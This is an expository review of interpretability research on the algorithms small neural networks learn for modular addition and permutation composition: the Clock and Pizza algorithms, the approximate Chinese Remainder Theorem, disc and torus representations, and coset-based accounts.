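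The first clue was that the embeddings were made of waves. Only six of 56 possible frequencies were substantially present in them, and the later parts of the network used five of these: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of five Clock terms, one per frequency, explained 95 per cent of the variance in the logits. Ablations also supported the Clock explanation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the network's predictions much worse, while removing everything else improved them, cutting the loss (the error that training minimises) by 70 per cent. Four more networks, trained from other seeds, also fitted the Clock, but each used three or four frequencies, which differed between networks.

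The Clock must also multiply two numbers that both depend on the input, which attention can do. A head multiplies the content it copies by an attention weight, so if both vary as waves, the output contains products of waves. In this network, each head's attention to the first number followed a wave of a single frequency, which explained about 98 or 99 per cent of the variance. Two of the four heads each multiplied its wave by content of the same frequency. The other two cancelled each other's variation and only strengthened the embeddings.

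The two multiplying heads worked at frequencies 35 and 52, so for the other three frequencies the products had to come from the MLP. Nanda and colleagues showed that the MLP's output contained the right waves of a + b but did not explain how its neurons produced them. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the 2023 analysis for treating the MLP as a black box, describing only its inputs and outputs.

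### The Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers for p = 59 with every attention weight fixed at the same constant, so that attention could add the two embeddings before the MLP but not multiply them together. The networks still learned the task perfectly, and their embeddings still formed circles.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two embeddings instead of adding their angles. The average is the midpoint between two points on the circle, so it usually falls inside the circle, like a topping on a pizza. The sum formulas for sines and cosines give its coordinates:

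midpoint = cos(w_k(a−b)/2) · (cos(w_k(a+b)/2), sin(w_k(a+b)/2)).

The part in brackets is a direction at half the angle of the answer. The factor in front depends only on the difference between a and b. Its size sets the midpoint's distance from the centre, and a negative value flips the midpoint to the opposite side.

For 8 + 6 modulo 12, the points at 240° and 180° have their midpoint at (−0.75, −0.433), which is at 210° and 0.866 from the centre. For 0 + 2, which has the same answer, the midpoint is also 0.866 from the centre but at 30°, on the opposite side. The midpoints of all pairs with the answer 2 lie on the line through 30° and 210°. Each possible answer has its own line, and the region closest to a line is a pair of opposite pizza slices. The network has to compute which pair of slices contains the midpoint, but it doesn't need to distinguish between the two slices in that pair.

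Doubling the angle does this, since twice 30° is 60° and twice 210° is 420°, which is also 60°. A network can double an angle approximately with absolute values, because

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.

Both sides equal 1 at 0°, 0 at 45° and −1 at 90°, and they never differ by more than about 0.17. Absolute values are easy for ReLU neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Write the midpoint as (x, y) and let t = w_k(a+b)/2. Then

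|x| − |y| = |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| · (|cos t| − |sin t|) ≈ |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a+b)).

The same trick with the axes turned by 45° gives the sine:

(|x+y| − |x−y|)/√2 ≈ |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| · sin(w_k(a+b)).

From here the Pizza scores the candidates exactly as the Clock does, so its logit is

|cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a+b−c)).

In the example, |x| − |y| is 0.317 and the second expression is 0.612, which together give a point at about 63°. The exact angle for 2 is 60°, but 2 is still the nearest number and gets the highest logit, 0.69, compared with 0.61 for 3 and 0.58 for 1.

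Trained networks use more than these few absolute values. In one network without attention that Zhong and colleagues took apart, 44 neurons handled a single circle. Yip and colleagues explained how so many neurons double an angle together. Each neuron has a preferred direction φ, and its activation is highest when the midpoint lies in that direction. Its outgoing weights then favour the answer at the angle 2φ. A neuron that prefers 30° and one that prefers 210° therefore support the same answer. If the preferred directions covered the circle evenly and without gaps, the total would be exact:

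∫ ReLU(cos(t − φ)) · cos(w_k c − 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(2t − w_k c),

where φ runs over the full circle. A real layer has finitely many neurons, so it approximates this integral with a sum, much as one estimates the area under a curve with rectangles. In the network they studied most closely, the error was 3 to 5 per cent. He and colleagues saw the same doubling, from φ at the input to 2φ at the output, in ReLU networks trained for p = 23.

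The 44 neurons and the few absolute values in the worked example carry out different steps. Zhong and colleagues count both as Pizza because they define the algorithm by the factor |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| in its logits, whatever circuit produces it. They justify this definition by proving that any expression which treats a and b alike and only adds up their sines and cosines must contain the factor cos(w_k(a−b)/2).

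### Opposite points

The Pizza algorithm fails when two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On the clock face, 1 is at 30° and 7 is at 210°, so their midpoint is the centre. The pairs 2 and 8 and 3 and 9 have the same midpoint, although the three pairs have different sums (8, 10 and 0). The factor |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| is zero for all these pairs, so every candidate answer gets the same logit. The Clock algorithm still works for these pairs because it puts 1 + 7, for example, at 240° with full strength.

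When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but some pairs are nearly opposite, and for those pairs a little noise can change the answer. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. One of the Pizza networks for p = 59 used the frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Two numbers that differ by 26 are nearly opposite on the frequency-17 circle, where the factor is only 0.03. The factor is 0.53 on the frequency-3 circle and 0.34 on the frequency-44 circle, so those two circles can determine the answer.

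Zhong and colleagues also found a more specific repair. Each of the three circles had a companion with twice its frequency, on which opposite points coincide. On the clock face with k = 2, for example, 1 and 7 are both at 60°. The companion adds

−cos(w_k(a−b)) · cos(w_k(a+b−c))

to the logits. For 1 + 7 the first cosine is −1, so the companion's contribution is highest for the correct answer, 8. For numbers close together on the original circle it counts against the correct answer, but there the main circle has a large lead to spare. The companions mattered little by the end of training, when removing all three lowered the accuracy only from 100 to 99.7 per cent. Zhong and colleagues suspect that they help early on and that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, later shrinks them.

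Yip and colleagues found a correction of the same form in their own constant-attention networks, where most neurons also responded weakly at twice their main frequency. With this correction included, the Clock formula explained 98 per cent of the variance in the logits and the Pizza formula only 86 per cent, even though the network could not use attention to multiply. When they kept only the part of the logits that comes from absolute values, the Clock formula explained 85 per cent and the Pizza formula 99 per cent. The correction evens out the Pizza's dependence on a − b, so the Pizza's output plus the correction looks like a Clock's. These networks had much weaker weight decay than those of Zhong and colleagues, which may be why the correction survived.

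### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues compared Model A, a constant-attention network, with Model B, a standard transformer. Model A is the Pizza network, although one sentence of their paper swaps the labels. The two networks choose the same answer for every pair of numbers but produce different logits, so they compute the same function only if the output is taken to be the answer. Much of the evidence that they use different algorithms comes from the difference in logits.

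Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in each of the two embeddings. If a network only adds the embeddings, changing either one by the same amount has the same effect. If it multiplies them, the effects usually differ. For example, in 3 × 5, raising the 3 by 1 adds 5, while raising the 5 by 1 adds 3. Averaged over 100 random combinations of a, b and c, gradient symmetricity was 99.37 per cent for Model A and 33.36 per cent for Model B.

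A second measure, distance irrelevance, uses the logit of the correct answer, which depends on a − b in the Pizza algorithm. It is the standard deviation of the correct logits among pairs with the same difference, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. An exact Pizza algorithm would score 0. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85.

The high score is harder to interpret than the low one. An exact Clock would give every correct answer the same logit, which makes the ratio 0/0. Model B's 0.85 describes variation that the Clock formula does not predict. Zhong and colleagues examined Model B's circles separately and found that this variation depended on a + b. They guessed that the final scoring step was imperfect. They treat low distance irrelevance as the decisive sign of a Pizza, and use high gradient symmetricity to rule out a Clock. Sager, Vilimelis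 Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, still used distance irrelevance to classify their networks, all of which scored above 0.97.

Zhong and colleagues also deleted all but one circle from the embeddings, which they call circle isolation. Model A's accuracy then fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as expected from the Pizza algorithm when the two inputs' points are nearly opposite on the circle. Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b. Model A answered 32.8 per cent of pairs correctly with a single circle. With the three largest circles, Model A reached 91.4 per cent and Model B 100 per cent.

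With one circle isolated, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in Model A's logits on each of the three circles, and the Clock formula explained about 75 per cent. Sager and colleagues generated artificial logits from each formula and found that either one explains 81 per cent of the variance of the other. This overlap follows from the Pizza formula's extra factor, |cos|. The average of |cos| over a full turn is 2/π and the average of its square is 1/2, so the shared variance is (2/π)² ÷ (1/2) = 8/π², or about 0.81. The wrong formula should therefore explain 75 or 80 per cent of the variance, so the Clock formula's result does not mean that Model A is three-quarters Clock, and only the gap between that level and a full fit distinguishes the two formulas.

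All these tests favour the Pizza formula for Model A. They are weaker evidence for the Clock in Model B, because they mostly show that Model B lacks the features of a Pizza. Asymmetric gradients and logits that do not depend on a − b would also fit other procedures that nobody had thought of in 2023.

### From Pizza to Clock

To find out what determines the algorithm, Zhong and colleagues built networks that lie between the two designs. They replaced each head's table of attention weights M with

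M′ = αM + (1 − α)J,

where J is a table filled with ones. The number α is the attention rate. At α = 1 attention works normally, and at α = 0 it is constant. They trained many one-layer transformers with α drawn at random between 0 and 1, first at a fixed width of 128 (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token) and then at widths from 32 to 512. They kept the runs that reached 100 per cent accuracy on unseen pairs.

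At low attention rates most of the networks with circular embeddings were Pizzas, and at high rates most were Clocks. The change was fairly sharp, and Zhong and colleagues compare it to a phase transition. The attention rate at which it happened rose almost linearly with network width. They attribute this to wider networks having more powerful linear layers, while an attention weight remains a single number at any width. A wider network therefore needs more attention before it tends to learn the Clock's multiplication. The pattern persisted when they used a smoother function in place of ReLU, gave the two numbers separate embeddings, or added an equals sign to the input.

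Transformers with normal attention do not always learn the Clock. Following the trend to a width of 1,024, the researchers trained transformers with normal attention (α = 1) and after several tries obtained one that was a Pizza by both measures, with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 99.5 per cent. The architecture and training data were compatible with either algorithm, and the random initialization could determine which one the network learned. In another network with normal attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then faded.

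Some networks fell between the two groups. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these are hybrids, in which some circles work as Clocks and others as Pizzas. This is possible because the circles contribute to the logits separately. A network may therefore run no single algorithm, even if each of its circles does. The boundary between the groups is also partly a convention. Zhong and colleagues describe typical Pizzas as scoring below 0.4 on distance irrelevance, but set the cut-off at 0.6.

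### Networks without circles

The phase diagram covers only networks whose embeddings form circles, and most of the trained networks did not have such embeddings. Zhong and colleagues checked whether each of the four largest patterns of variation in the embeddings was a wave of one frequency, and called a network circular if the match was at least 99.5 per cent on average. Among one-layer transformers that had learned the task perfectly, 34.31 per cent were circular. The share was 9.95 per cent with two layers, 11.55 per cent with three and 6.08 per cent with four.

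In some of the other networks, the numbers lay along a line, and in others they traced a looping curve in three dimensions. Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of these networks for later. In simple networks with one hidden layer and no attention, concatenating the two embeddings instead of adding them made circles rarer and distance irrelevance much higher.

The two-thirds of one-layer networks that failed the cut-off did not necessarily run a third algorithm. The cut-off is strict, and a network can fail it while still using circles. For example, if two circles are about equally large, principal component analysis (the standard method of extracting the main patterns) can return mixtures of the two, and a mixture of two frequencies does not match a single wave. But neither the Clock nor the Pizza had been shown to describe these networks, so in 2023 the algorithm was unknown for most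 of the transformers that had mastered modular addition.

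## Are Clock and Pizza really two different algorithms?

The view that Clock and Pizza are one algorithm combines two claims. The first is that the networks Zhong and colleagues called Clocks do not add angles as the Clock description requires, which researchers can check by looking at activations. The second is that the remaining differences are too small to make two algorithms, which researchers can judge only after deciding which differences matter.

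### Adding by remainders

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that all the networks it studied follow one strategy, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, if p is a product of factors, no two of which share a divisor greater than 1, then the remainders after division by each factor identify any number from 0 to p − 1. One can therefore add modulo p by adding modulo each factor separately.

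For 8 + 6 modulo 12, the factors are 3 and 4. Dividing 8 and 6 by 3 leaves remainders of 2 and 0, which add to 2, so the answer must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. Dividing them by 4 leaves remainders of 0 and 2, which also add to 2, so the answer must be 2, 6 or 10. Only 2 is on both lists. Each list is a coset, the set of all numbers from 0 to 11 with a given remainder.

Two circles can also identify an answer that neither identifies alone. On a 12-hour clock face with k = 4, consecutive numbers are 120° apart, so 2, 5, 8 and 11 all lie at one point. With k = 3, they are 90° apart, so 2, 6 and 10 coincide. If the correct answer is 2 and a network adds the logits cos(w_k(a+b−c)) from these two circles, 2 gets a total of 2 and every other number gets at most 1.

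The exact method needs a p with suitable factors, which primes such as 59 and 113 lack. McCracken and colleagues originally expected networks to use this method whenever p had such factors. For p = 66, networks favoured frequencies that share a factor with 66. But they often learned only one such frequency alongside others that share no factor with 66, and the neurons for both kinds of frequency behaved alike. The researchers therefore loosened the definition of a coset.

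With p = 66 and k = 11, the numbers 0, 6, 12 and 18 lie at the same point. With p = 67 and the same k, each is about 5.4° from the next. McCracken and colleagues call a run of neighbours like this an approximate coset. Which numbers are neighbours depends on the frequency. For p = 59 and k = 17, neighbours differ by 7, because 7 × 17 = 119, which is one more than twice 59. Relabelling the numbers so that neighbours get consecutive labels gives every neuron a wave of frequency 1. After this step, neurons from MLPs, Pizza networks and Clock networks look much the same.

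### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

The argument assumes that each neuron in the first MLP layer is "simple", which means that it receives one wave in a plus one wave in b, both of the same frequency:

cos(w_k(a − s)) + cos(w_k(b − t)).

The shifts (phases) s and t differ from neuron to neuron. Each neuron's outgoing weight to an answer c is proportional to cos(w_k(c − s − t)). On the clock face with k = 1, a neuron with s = 8 and t = 6 responds most strongly to 8 + 6 and gives the most support to 2. It responds almost as strongly to 9 + 6, and it supports 1 and 3 almost as much as 2, so it favours a neighbourhood of answers. Neurons at other frequencies favour other neighbourhoods, and the correct answer is the number that all these neighbourhoods contain. McCracken and colleagues call this strategy the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

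They also estimate how many frequencies it needs. If a network uses m frequencies chosen at random, then with probability at least ρ the correct logit leads every other by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For ρ = ½ and δ ≈ 0.156, this reduces to m > ln p, so a network needs 5 frequencies for p = 59 and only 9 for p = 4,999. The formula is better treated as an estimate than a guarantee, because its derivation uses approximations that are poor for some frequencies. Consistent with the formula, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of p in networks trained with moduli from single digits to several thousand.

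However, in MLPs with a single hidden layer and no learned embedding, the number of frequencies grows linearly with p rather than logarithmically. These networks use about p/2 frequencies, the maximum possible. For example, the ReLU networks that He and colleagues trained for p = 23 used all 11 frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found that adding a learned embedding or a second hidden layer sharply reduces the number of frequencies, but they do not know why.

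The assumption of simple neurons is well supported in the first layer. McCracken and colleagues replaced each neuron's input with the best-fitting pair of waves, and accuracy stayed at 100 per cent over a wide range of learning rates and weight decays. In transformers with several layers, fitting the neurons in later layers also required waves in a + b. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) proves that a neuron trained by itself need not settle on one frequency, so the task alone does not guarantee the single-frequency pattern.

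Simple neurons may also explain the networks whose embeddings did not form circles. McCracken and colleagues found that the looping curves appear when one plots components of different frequencies against each other, and that components of the same frequency form circles. If this holds generally, many of the networks that Zhong and colleagues left unexplained used circles.

### Discs and tori

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used the same model of a neuron to test the factual claim about Clocks. They took all the neurons of one frequency together and asked what shape the p² pairs of inputs form in the values that enter the ReLUs. The answer depends on the phases. If every neuron has s = t, its input is

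(cos w_k a + cos w_k b) · cos(w_k s) + (sin w_k a + sin w_k b) · sin(w_k s).

The two brackets are the same for every neuron and equal twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint. So however many neurons there are, their inputs depend on only two quantities (in linear algebra terms, they have rank 2), and the pairs of values these quantities take fill a disc.

If s and t vary independently, the neurons' inputs depend on four quantities, the cosines and sines of w_k a and w_k b. These give the position of a on one circle and of b on another. The set of all pairs of positions is a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the two cosines together and the two sines together projects the torus onto the disc.

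The projection loses information. On the clock face with k = 1, a neuron with equal phases receives zero from the pair 1 and 7, whatever its phase, because the two waves cancel. The same happens for 2 and 8. But a neuron with phases s = 1 and t = 7 receives the maximum, 2, from 1 and 7, and supports the right answer, 8. A layer with independent phases therefore doesn't have the Pizza's difficulty with opposite points.

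Neither shape is the circle that the Clock description requires. The coordinates of the Clock's point at the angle w_k(a+b) contain products such as cos(w_k a) · cos(w_k b), but adding a wave in a to a wave in b produces no products. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

### What the Clock networks contain

The architecture largely determines the phases. If a network adds the two embeddings before the MLP, each neuron applies the same weights to both, so its phases for the two inputs must be equal. If the network concatenates them, each input has its own weights and the phases can differ. It was unclear whether the phases would be equal in transformers with ordinary attention.

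Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. In the Clock's frequency-21 neurons, two principal components explained more than 99 per cent of the variance, and the points formed a disc. The Pizza's frequency-17 neurons gave nearly the same result. In an MLP with concatenated embeddings, four components each explained about 25 per cent of the variance, and the points formed a torus.

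For a larger comparison, they trained many networks with one hidden layer and recorded which pair (a, b) activated each neuron most. When the phases are equal, this pair always has a = b. They call the distribution of these pairs for an architecture its phase alignment distribution. They also recorded each neuron's centre of activation, an average over all pairs. They compared architectures using maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the distance between two distributions and is zero when they are identical.

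| Networks compared | Strongest pair | Centre of activation |
|---|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| Added embeddings and constant attention | 0.097 | 0.058 |
| Added embeddings and ordinary attention | 0.124 | 0.069 |
| Ordinary attention and concatenated embeddings | 0.172 | 0.195 |
| Constant attention and concatenated embeddings | 0.199 | 0.213 |
| Added and concatenated embeddings | 0.289 | 0.261 |

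These values come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 0.0237 and 0.0181 for the two kinds of attention, which are lower but support the same conclusion. The main text also describes 703 networks drawn from four architectures, but two appendices describe 703 of each architecture, or 2,812 in total. The larger number seems more likely, since 703 is not divisible by four.

Even the smallest differences in the table are statistically significant, so constant and ordinary attention don't produce identical distributions. But significance is weak evidence of an important difference here, because a test on 20,000 neurons sampled from each distribution can detect very small differences.

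Other results in the paper fit its conclusion less well. When the researchers measured only how far each neuron's centre of activation lay from the line a = b, both kinds of transformer were further from the networks with added embeddings (0.77 and 0.75) than from those with concatenated embeddings (0.70 and 0.64). When they used the strongest pair instead, the order reversed. On gradient symmetricity, one of the 2023 measures, the two kinds of attention differed by 0.775, which the appendix labels a very strong difference. The appendix still describes the two as "very close to each other under all metrics" and as far from vector addition, although the main text identifies their disc with vector addition.

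The small part of the activations that the disc leaves out may explain some of this. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that a few neurons in transformers with ordinary attention also carry a wave in a + b, and they describe attention as a weak nonlinearity. The disc provides no signal for opposite points, so even a component with under 1 per cent of the variance could determine the answer there. This could explain why, when Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle, accuracy depended on a − b in the Pizza network but not in the Clock network.

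The disc also contradicts some descriptions of the Clock more than others. Zhong and colleagues said the multiplication happens in attention, and the disc is strong evidence against that for most neurons. Nanda and colleagues said only that the attention and MLP layers produce the products together, and they found the waves in a + b after the ReLU, not before it. In their network, attention multiplied at only two of the five frequencies. A disc at the MLP's input is compatible with their account. So the factual point is largely right about the Clock as Zhong and colleagues described it, but the two kinds of transformer are similar, not identical.

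### One map, several routes

McCracken and colleagues compare their template to breadth-first search, which explores a network of linked points by visiting nearer points before farther ones. Breadth-first search can use different data structures and still be the same algorithm. Similarly, they regard Clock and Pizza as two implementations of the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "algorithm". Zhong and colleagues use it for what a network does with each circle, while McCracken and colleagues use it for the strategy of the whole network. A network could run the Pizza on each of three circles and combine the three by the remainder strategy, so both descriptions could be true of it. McCracken and colleagues place their template on Marr's computational level. If it belongs there, it doesn't settle how many algorithms exist on the level below.

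The template is also broad. McCracken and colleagues prove that simple neurons activate on approximate cosets, but they acknowledge that every sinusoidal function satisfies the theorem, which they attribute to a "very powerful definition". An approximate coset has no maximum length, so it can include half of the numbers or all of them. A network that actually multiplied in its attention layer, as in the original Clock, would fit the template too. So evidence for the template is not evidence that Clock and Pizza work alike in their more detailed steps. The template does rule out some procedures, such as adding a and b as ordinary numbers and subtracting p if the sum is p or more, which requires no circles.

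The torus is a harder case for the unification, since the researchers' own measure separates it clearly from the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues reply that all the architectures approximate a single map from the torus to the circle,

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) → (x₁x₃ − x₂x₄, x₁x₄ + x₂x₃),

and merely break it into different intermediate steps. Here x₁ and x₂ are the coordinates of a, and x₃ and x₄ those of b. On this view, the transformers learn a simpler shape from the same family as the torus.

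But this map is modular addition written in coordinates. Sharing it shows that the networks compute the same function and use the same circular code for numbers. The code is a real similarity, because a network could have used another. Still, two algorithms normally count as different if they take different intermediate steps between the same inputs and outputs. For example, adding the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time is a different algorithm from multiplying 100 by 101 and halving the result, though both give the same sum.

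The fact that the disc is a projection of the torus is also weak evidence that the two algorithms are the same. Another projection keeps x₁ and x₂ and discards x₃ and x₄. A network with that representation would encode a but not b, so it could not add them. Whether a projection matters depends on which information it discards and whether later layers need it. An intervention would distinguish the disc from the torus. On a single circle, exchanging the MLP inputs for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 changes nothing in a disc network, because both pairs are at the centre. In a torus network, the exchange should change the answer for 1 + 7 from 8 to 10. The disc and torus are therefore different realizations by Shapiro's test, which is whether two mechanisms differ in causally relevant properties.

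The unification has therefore mostly moved the boundary, which now falls most clearly between networks that add their embeddings, or nearly do, and networks that concatenate them. Sager and colleagues still used the older division in November 2026, when they tested whether their MLPs ran the Pizza and found that none did. These MLPs receive concatenated inputs, so one would expect tori based on the analysis by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues. The 2023 measure of distance irrelevance classifies such networks as Clocks.

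### Finer descriptions

Sager and colleagues also show how much variation researchers will accept within one algorithm. By changing the learning rule, they spread the computation over the equivalent of about 254 of a layer's 256 neurons instead of 154. They count the two networks as different circuits for the same algorithm because both use the same kind of waves to add.

Other descriptions would split the Pizza itself into different algorithms. He and colleagues trained networks with ReLU, then replaced it with other functions without changing any weights. The networks still answered every sum correctly with |x|, x² or x⁴, but with x or x³ their accuracy fell to about 4 per cent, roughly the level of guessing. ReLU(x) equals half of x plus half of |x|, and when the phases are evenly spread, the contributions from the x part cancel across the neurons. This leaves the absolute value, which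 the square can replace without changing the networks' answers.

Squaring gives each neuron's signal the factor cos²(w_k(a−b)/2), where the Pizza has |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)|. He and colleagues prove that if all frequencies contribute equally, the squared version has a peak at the correct answer and two about half as high at 2a and 2b. For 8 + 6 modulo 23, the main peak is at 14 and the false ones are at 16 and 12. Whether swapping |x| for x² changes the algorithm depends on whether the nonlinear step is part of the algorithm or a detail of its implementation.

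Yip and colleagues describe this step in even more detail, as numerical integration in which each neuron supplies one rectangle. Their description only adds to the claim that the MLP doubles an angle, so the two are compatible.

The extra detail let Yip and colleagues use the integral to calculate an upper limit on the MLP's error directly from its weights, in a number of steps proportional to the number of neurons. Running the MLP on all p² pairs would also confirm that it doubles angles, but would not show how. The calculated limit was 48 to 70 per cent of the size of the signal, depending on the frequency, which is more than ten times the true error. They attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of how errors from neighbouring rectangles cancel. Of 151 trained networks, 100 had neurons whose main input and output frequencies always matched, and in those networks the true errors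 were below 10 per cent for 82 per cent of the frequencies.

Bechtel and Mundale's view that the right grain for a comparison depends on its purpose fits these cases well. We can use the remainder template to estimate how many frequencies a network will need for a larger p, but not to predict which sums the network will get wrong if we delete all but one of its circles, because those errors depend on whether the MLP receives a disc or a torus.

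## Does the same dispute arise for tasks other than modular addition?

A similar dispute arose over combining permutations (rearrangements of a fixed set of objects), a task in the same family as modular addition. Three teams studied the same kind of small network trained on this task, and each described its algorithm differently. The third description accounts for much of what the first two teams saw. Transformers trained on long sequences of permutations are a clearer case of multiple realizability, because they seem to learn two different algorithms.

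### Permutations as matrices

There are six permutations of three objects in a row. One changes nothing, three swap two objects, and two move all three. Doing any two in succession has the same effect as one of the six, and each permutation has one that undoes it. A set with an operation like this is a group, provided that (ab)c always equals a(bc). The numbers from 0 to p − 1 form a group under modular addition. In that group a + b always equals b + a, but with permutations the order can matter. Swapping the first two places of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, while the same swaps in the opposite order give CAB.

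A matrix representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each member a of a group, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining members. If the three objects sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, three of the permutations rotate the triangle by 0°, 120° or 240°, and the three swaps reflect it. A 2 × 2 matrix can therefore describe each permutation. A smaller representation, the sign, assigns −1 to the swaps and 1 to the rest. Both representations are irreducible, meaning they do not split into smaller ones.

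Write ab for "do b, then a", and c⁻¹ for the permutation that undoes c. To check whether c equals ab, one can multiply three matrices and take the trace, which is the sum of the entries on the diagonal:

tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)) = tr(ρ(abc⁻¹)).

The trace of abc⁻¹ is highest when c is the right answer, because abc⁻¹ is then the identity, which has trace 2. For two of the wrong answers abc⁻¹ is a rotation with trace −1, and for the other three it is a reflection with trace 0.

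Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks use this procedure for any finite group. In modular addition the matrices are rotations by w_k·a and the trace is 2cos(w_k(a+b−c)), so the Clock is a special case.

### Matrices or cosets

Chughtai and colleagues tested the proposal mainly on a network that combines two permutations of five objects. There are 120 such permutations, which makes 14,400 pairs. The network has a separate embedding for each input and one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons.

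The traces of two representations, the sign representation and the four-dimensional standard representation, explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits. The embeddings consisted almost entirely of entries from the matrices of these two representations. The researchers could recover the matrix of the product, ρ(ab), almost exactly from the hidden neurons. Removing the standard part of ρ(ab) from the neurons raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing, while removing the parts that depended on a or b alone made no difference. The researchers did not explain how ReLU neurons could multiply two 4 × 4 matrices.

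In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with five and six objects and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case of multiplying the permutations' signs. They concluded that the neurons detect cosets. For example, the permutations that move the object in first place to third place form a coset, just as the numbers with a given remainder do in modular addition.

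A pair of neurons can test whether ab moves the last object to first place. If b moves the last object to place i, and a moves the object in place j to first place, then ab makes the move exactly when i = j. The first neuron receives i from one embedding and −j from the other, so its input is i − j, which is zero when the move happens. If i is greater than j, the neuron is active, and its outgoing weights favour permutations that do not make this move. The second neuron has the signs reversed and covers the cases where i is less than j. Five objects have 25 combinations of starting and finishing place, and the tests for all 25 together identify one permutation.

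Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six. For over 99.2 per cent of the neurons, they found a subgroup (a smaller group inside the larger one) whose cosets accounted for some of the variation in the neuron's input, and usually for nearly all of it. In 126 of the 128 five-object networks, removing the neurons without this pattern did not change accuracy.

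Most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits the coset account equally well. For the standard representation, the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹) equals the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus one. A network that counts shared cosets therefore produces the same logits, up to a constant, as one that multiplies matrices and takes a trace. Recovering ρ(ab) from the neurons doesn't distinguish the two accounts either. A permutation of five objects can be written as a 5 × 5 table with a 1 marking where each object goes, and the standard representation is this table with a redundant dimension removed. Neurons that together encode the results of the 25 coset tests therefore also encode ρ(ab), whether or not the network multiplies matrices.

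### Interventions that fit both tasks

To test their account, Stander and colleagues made some changes to the networks that should damage a coset circuit and others that should leave it intact. The results matched their predictions. They found it especially telling that replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss, which the matrix account gave no reason to expect.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then made the same changes to networks trained on addition modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing only 0, so a network cannot solve the task with exact cosets. They found the same pattern of results.

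| Change to the network | Accuracy, permutations of five objects | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the two embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

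The absolute value works in both kinds of network because the rest of ReLU's output cancels across neurons, which is also why it could replace ReLU in the networks for addition modulo 23. This cancellation does not require cosets. Even if networks for addition modulo 53 use the approximate cosets that McCracken and colleagues described, the interventions do not distinguish exact cosets from a much looser pattern. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but the fact that they did not is weak evidence for it.

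### One account of both observations

Wu and colleagues found a pattern that explains what both earlier teams saw. In the triangle example, if we draw an arrow from the centre to each corner, every rotation and reflection turns each arrow into one of the three. Wu and colleagues use the term ρ-set for a set of vectors that a representation ρ shuffles in this way. For five objects and the standard representation, the smallest useful ρ-set has five vectors in four dimensions.

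Each neuron uses two vectors from the set, u and v, and a fixed direction d that it shares with the other neurons in its circuit. Before the ReLU, its value is

uᵀρ(a)d − dᵀρ(b)v,

and its outgoing weight to the answer c is −uᵀρ(c)v. These expressions are combinations of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. They are also constant on cosets, because uᵀρ(a)d depends only on which vector in the set a⁻¹ turns u into. The circuit has a neuron, or a group of neurons, for every pair (u, v), and together they give c the logit

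−Σ uᵀρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹)v · ReLU(d·(u − v)).

In the triangle example, suppose d points upward and the three corners have heights 1, 0 and −1. Apart from a constant and a scale factor, the logit of c is minus the total distance by which a⁻¹cb⁻¹ raises corners. The right answer makes a⁻¹cb⁻¹ the identity, which moves nothing, so it scores 0. The five wrong answers score −1, −1, −2, −2 and −2. The network gets the right answer without multiplying ρ(a) by ρ(b) as a separate step.

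The new account also explains a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The group of permutations of five objects has two four-dimensional representations, but across 50 training runs networks learned the standard one much more often. The standard representation's smallest ρ-set has five vectors, so a full circuit needs 25 neurons, while the other's has ten vectors, so its circuit needs 100. A six-dimensional representation, which never appeared in those runs, would need 400 neurons.

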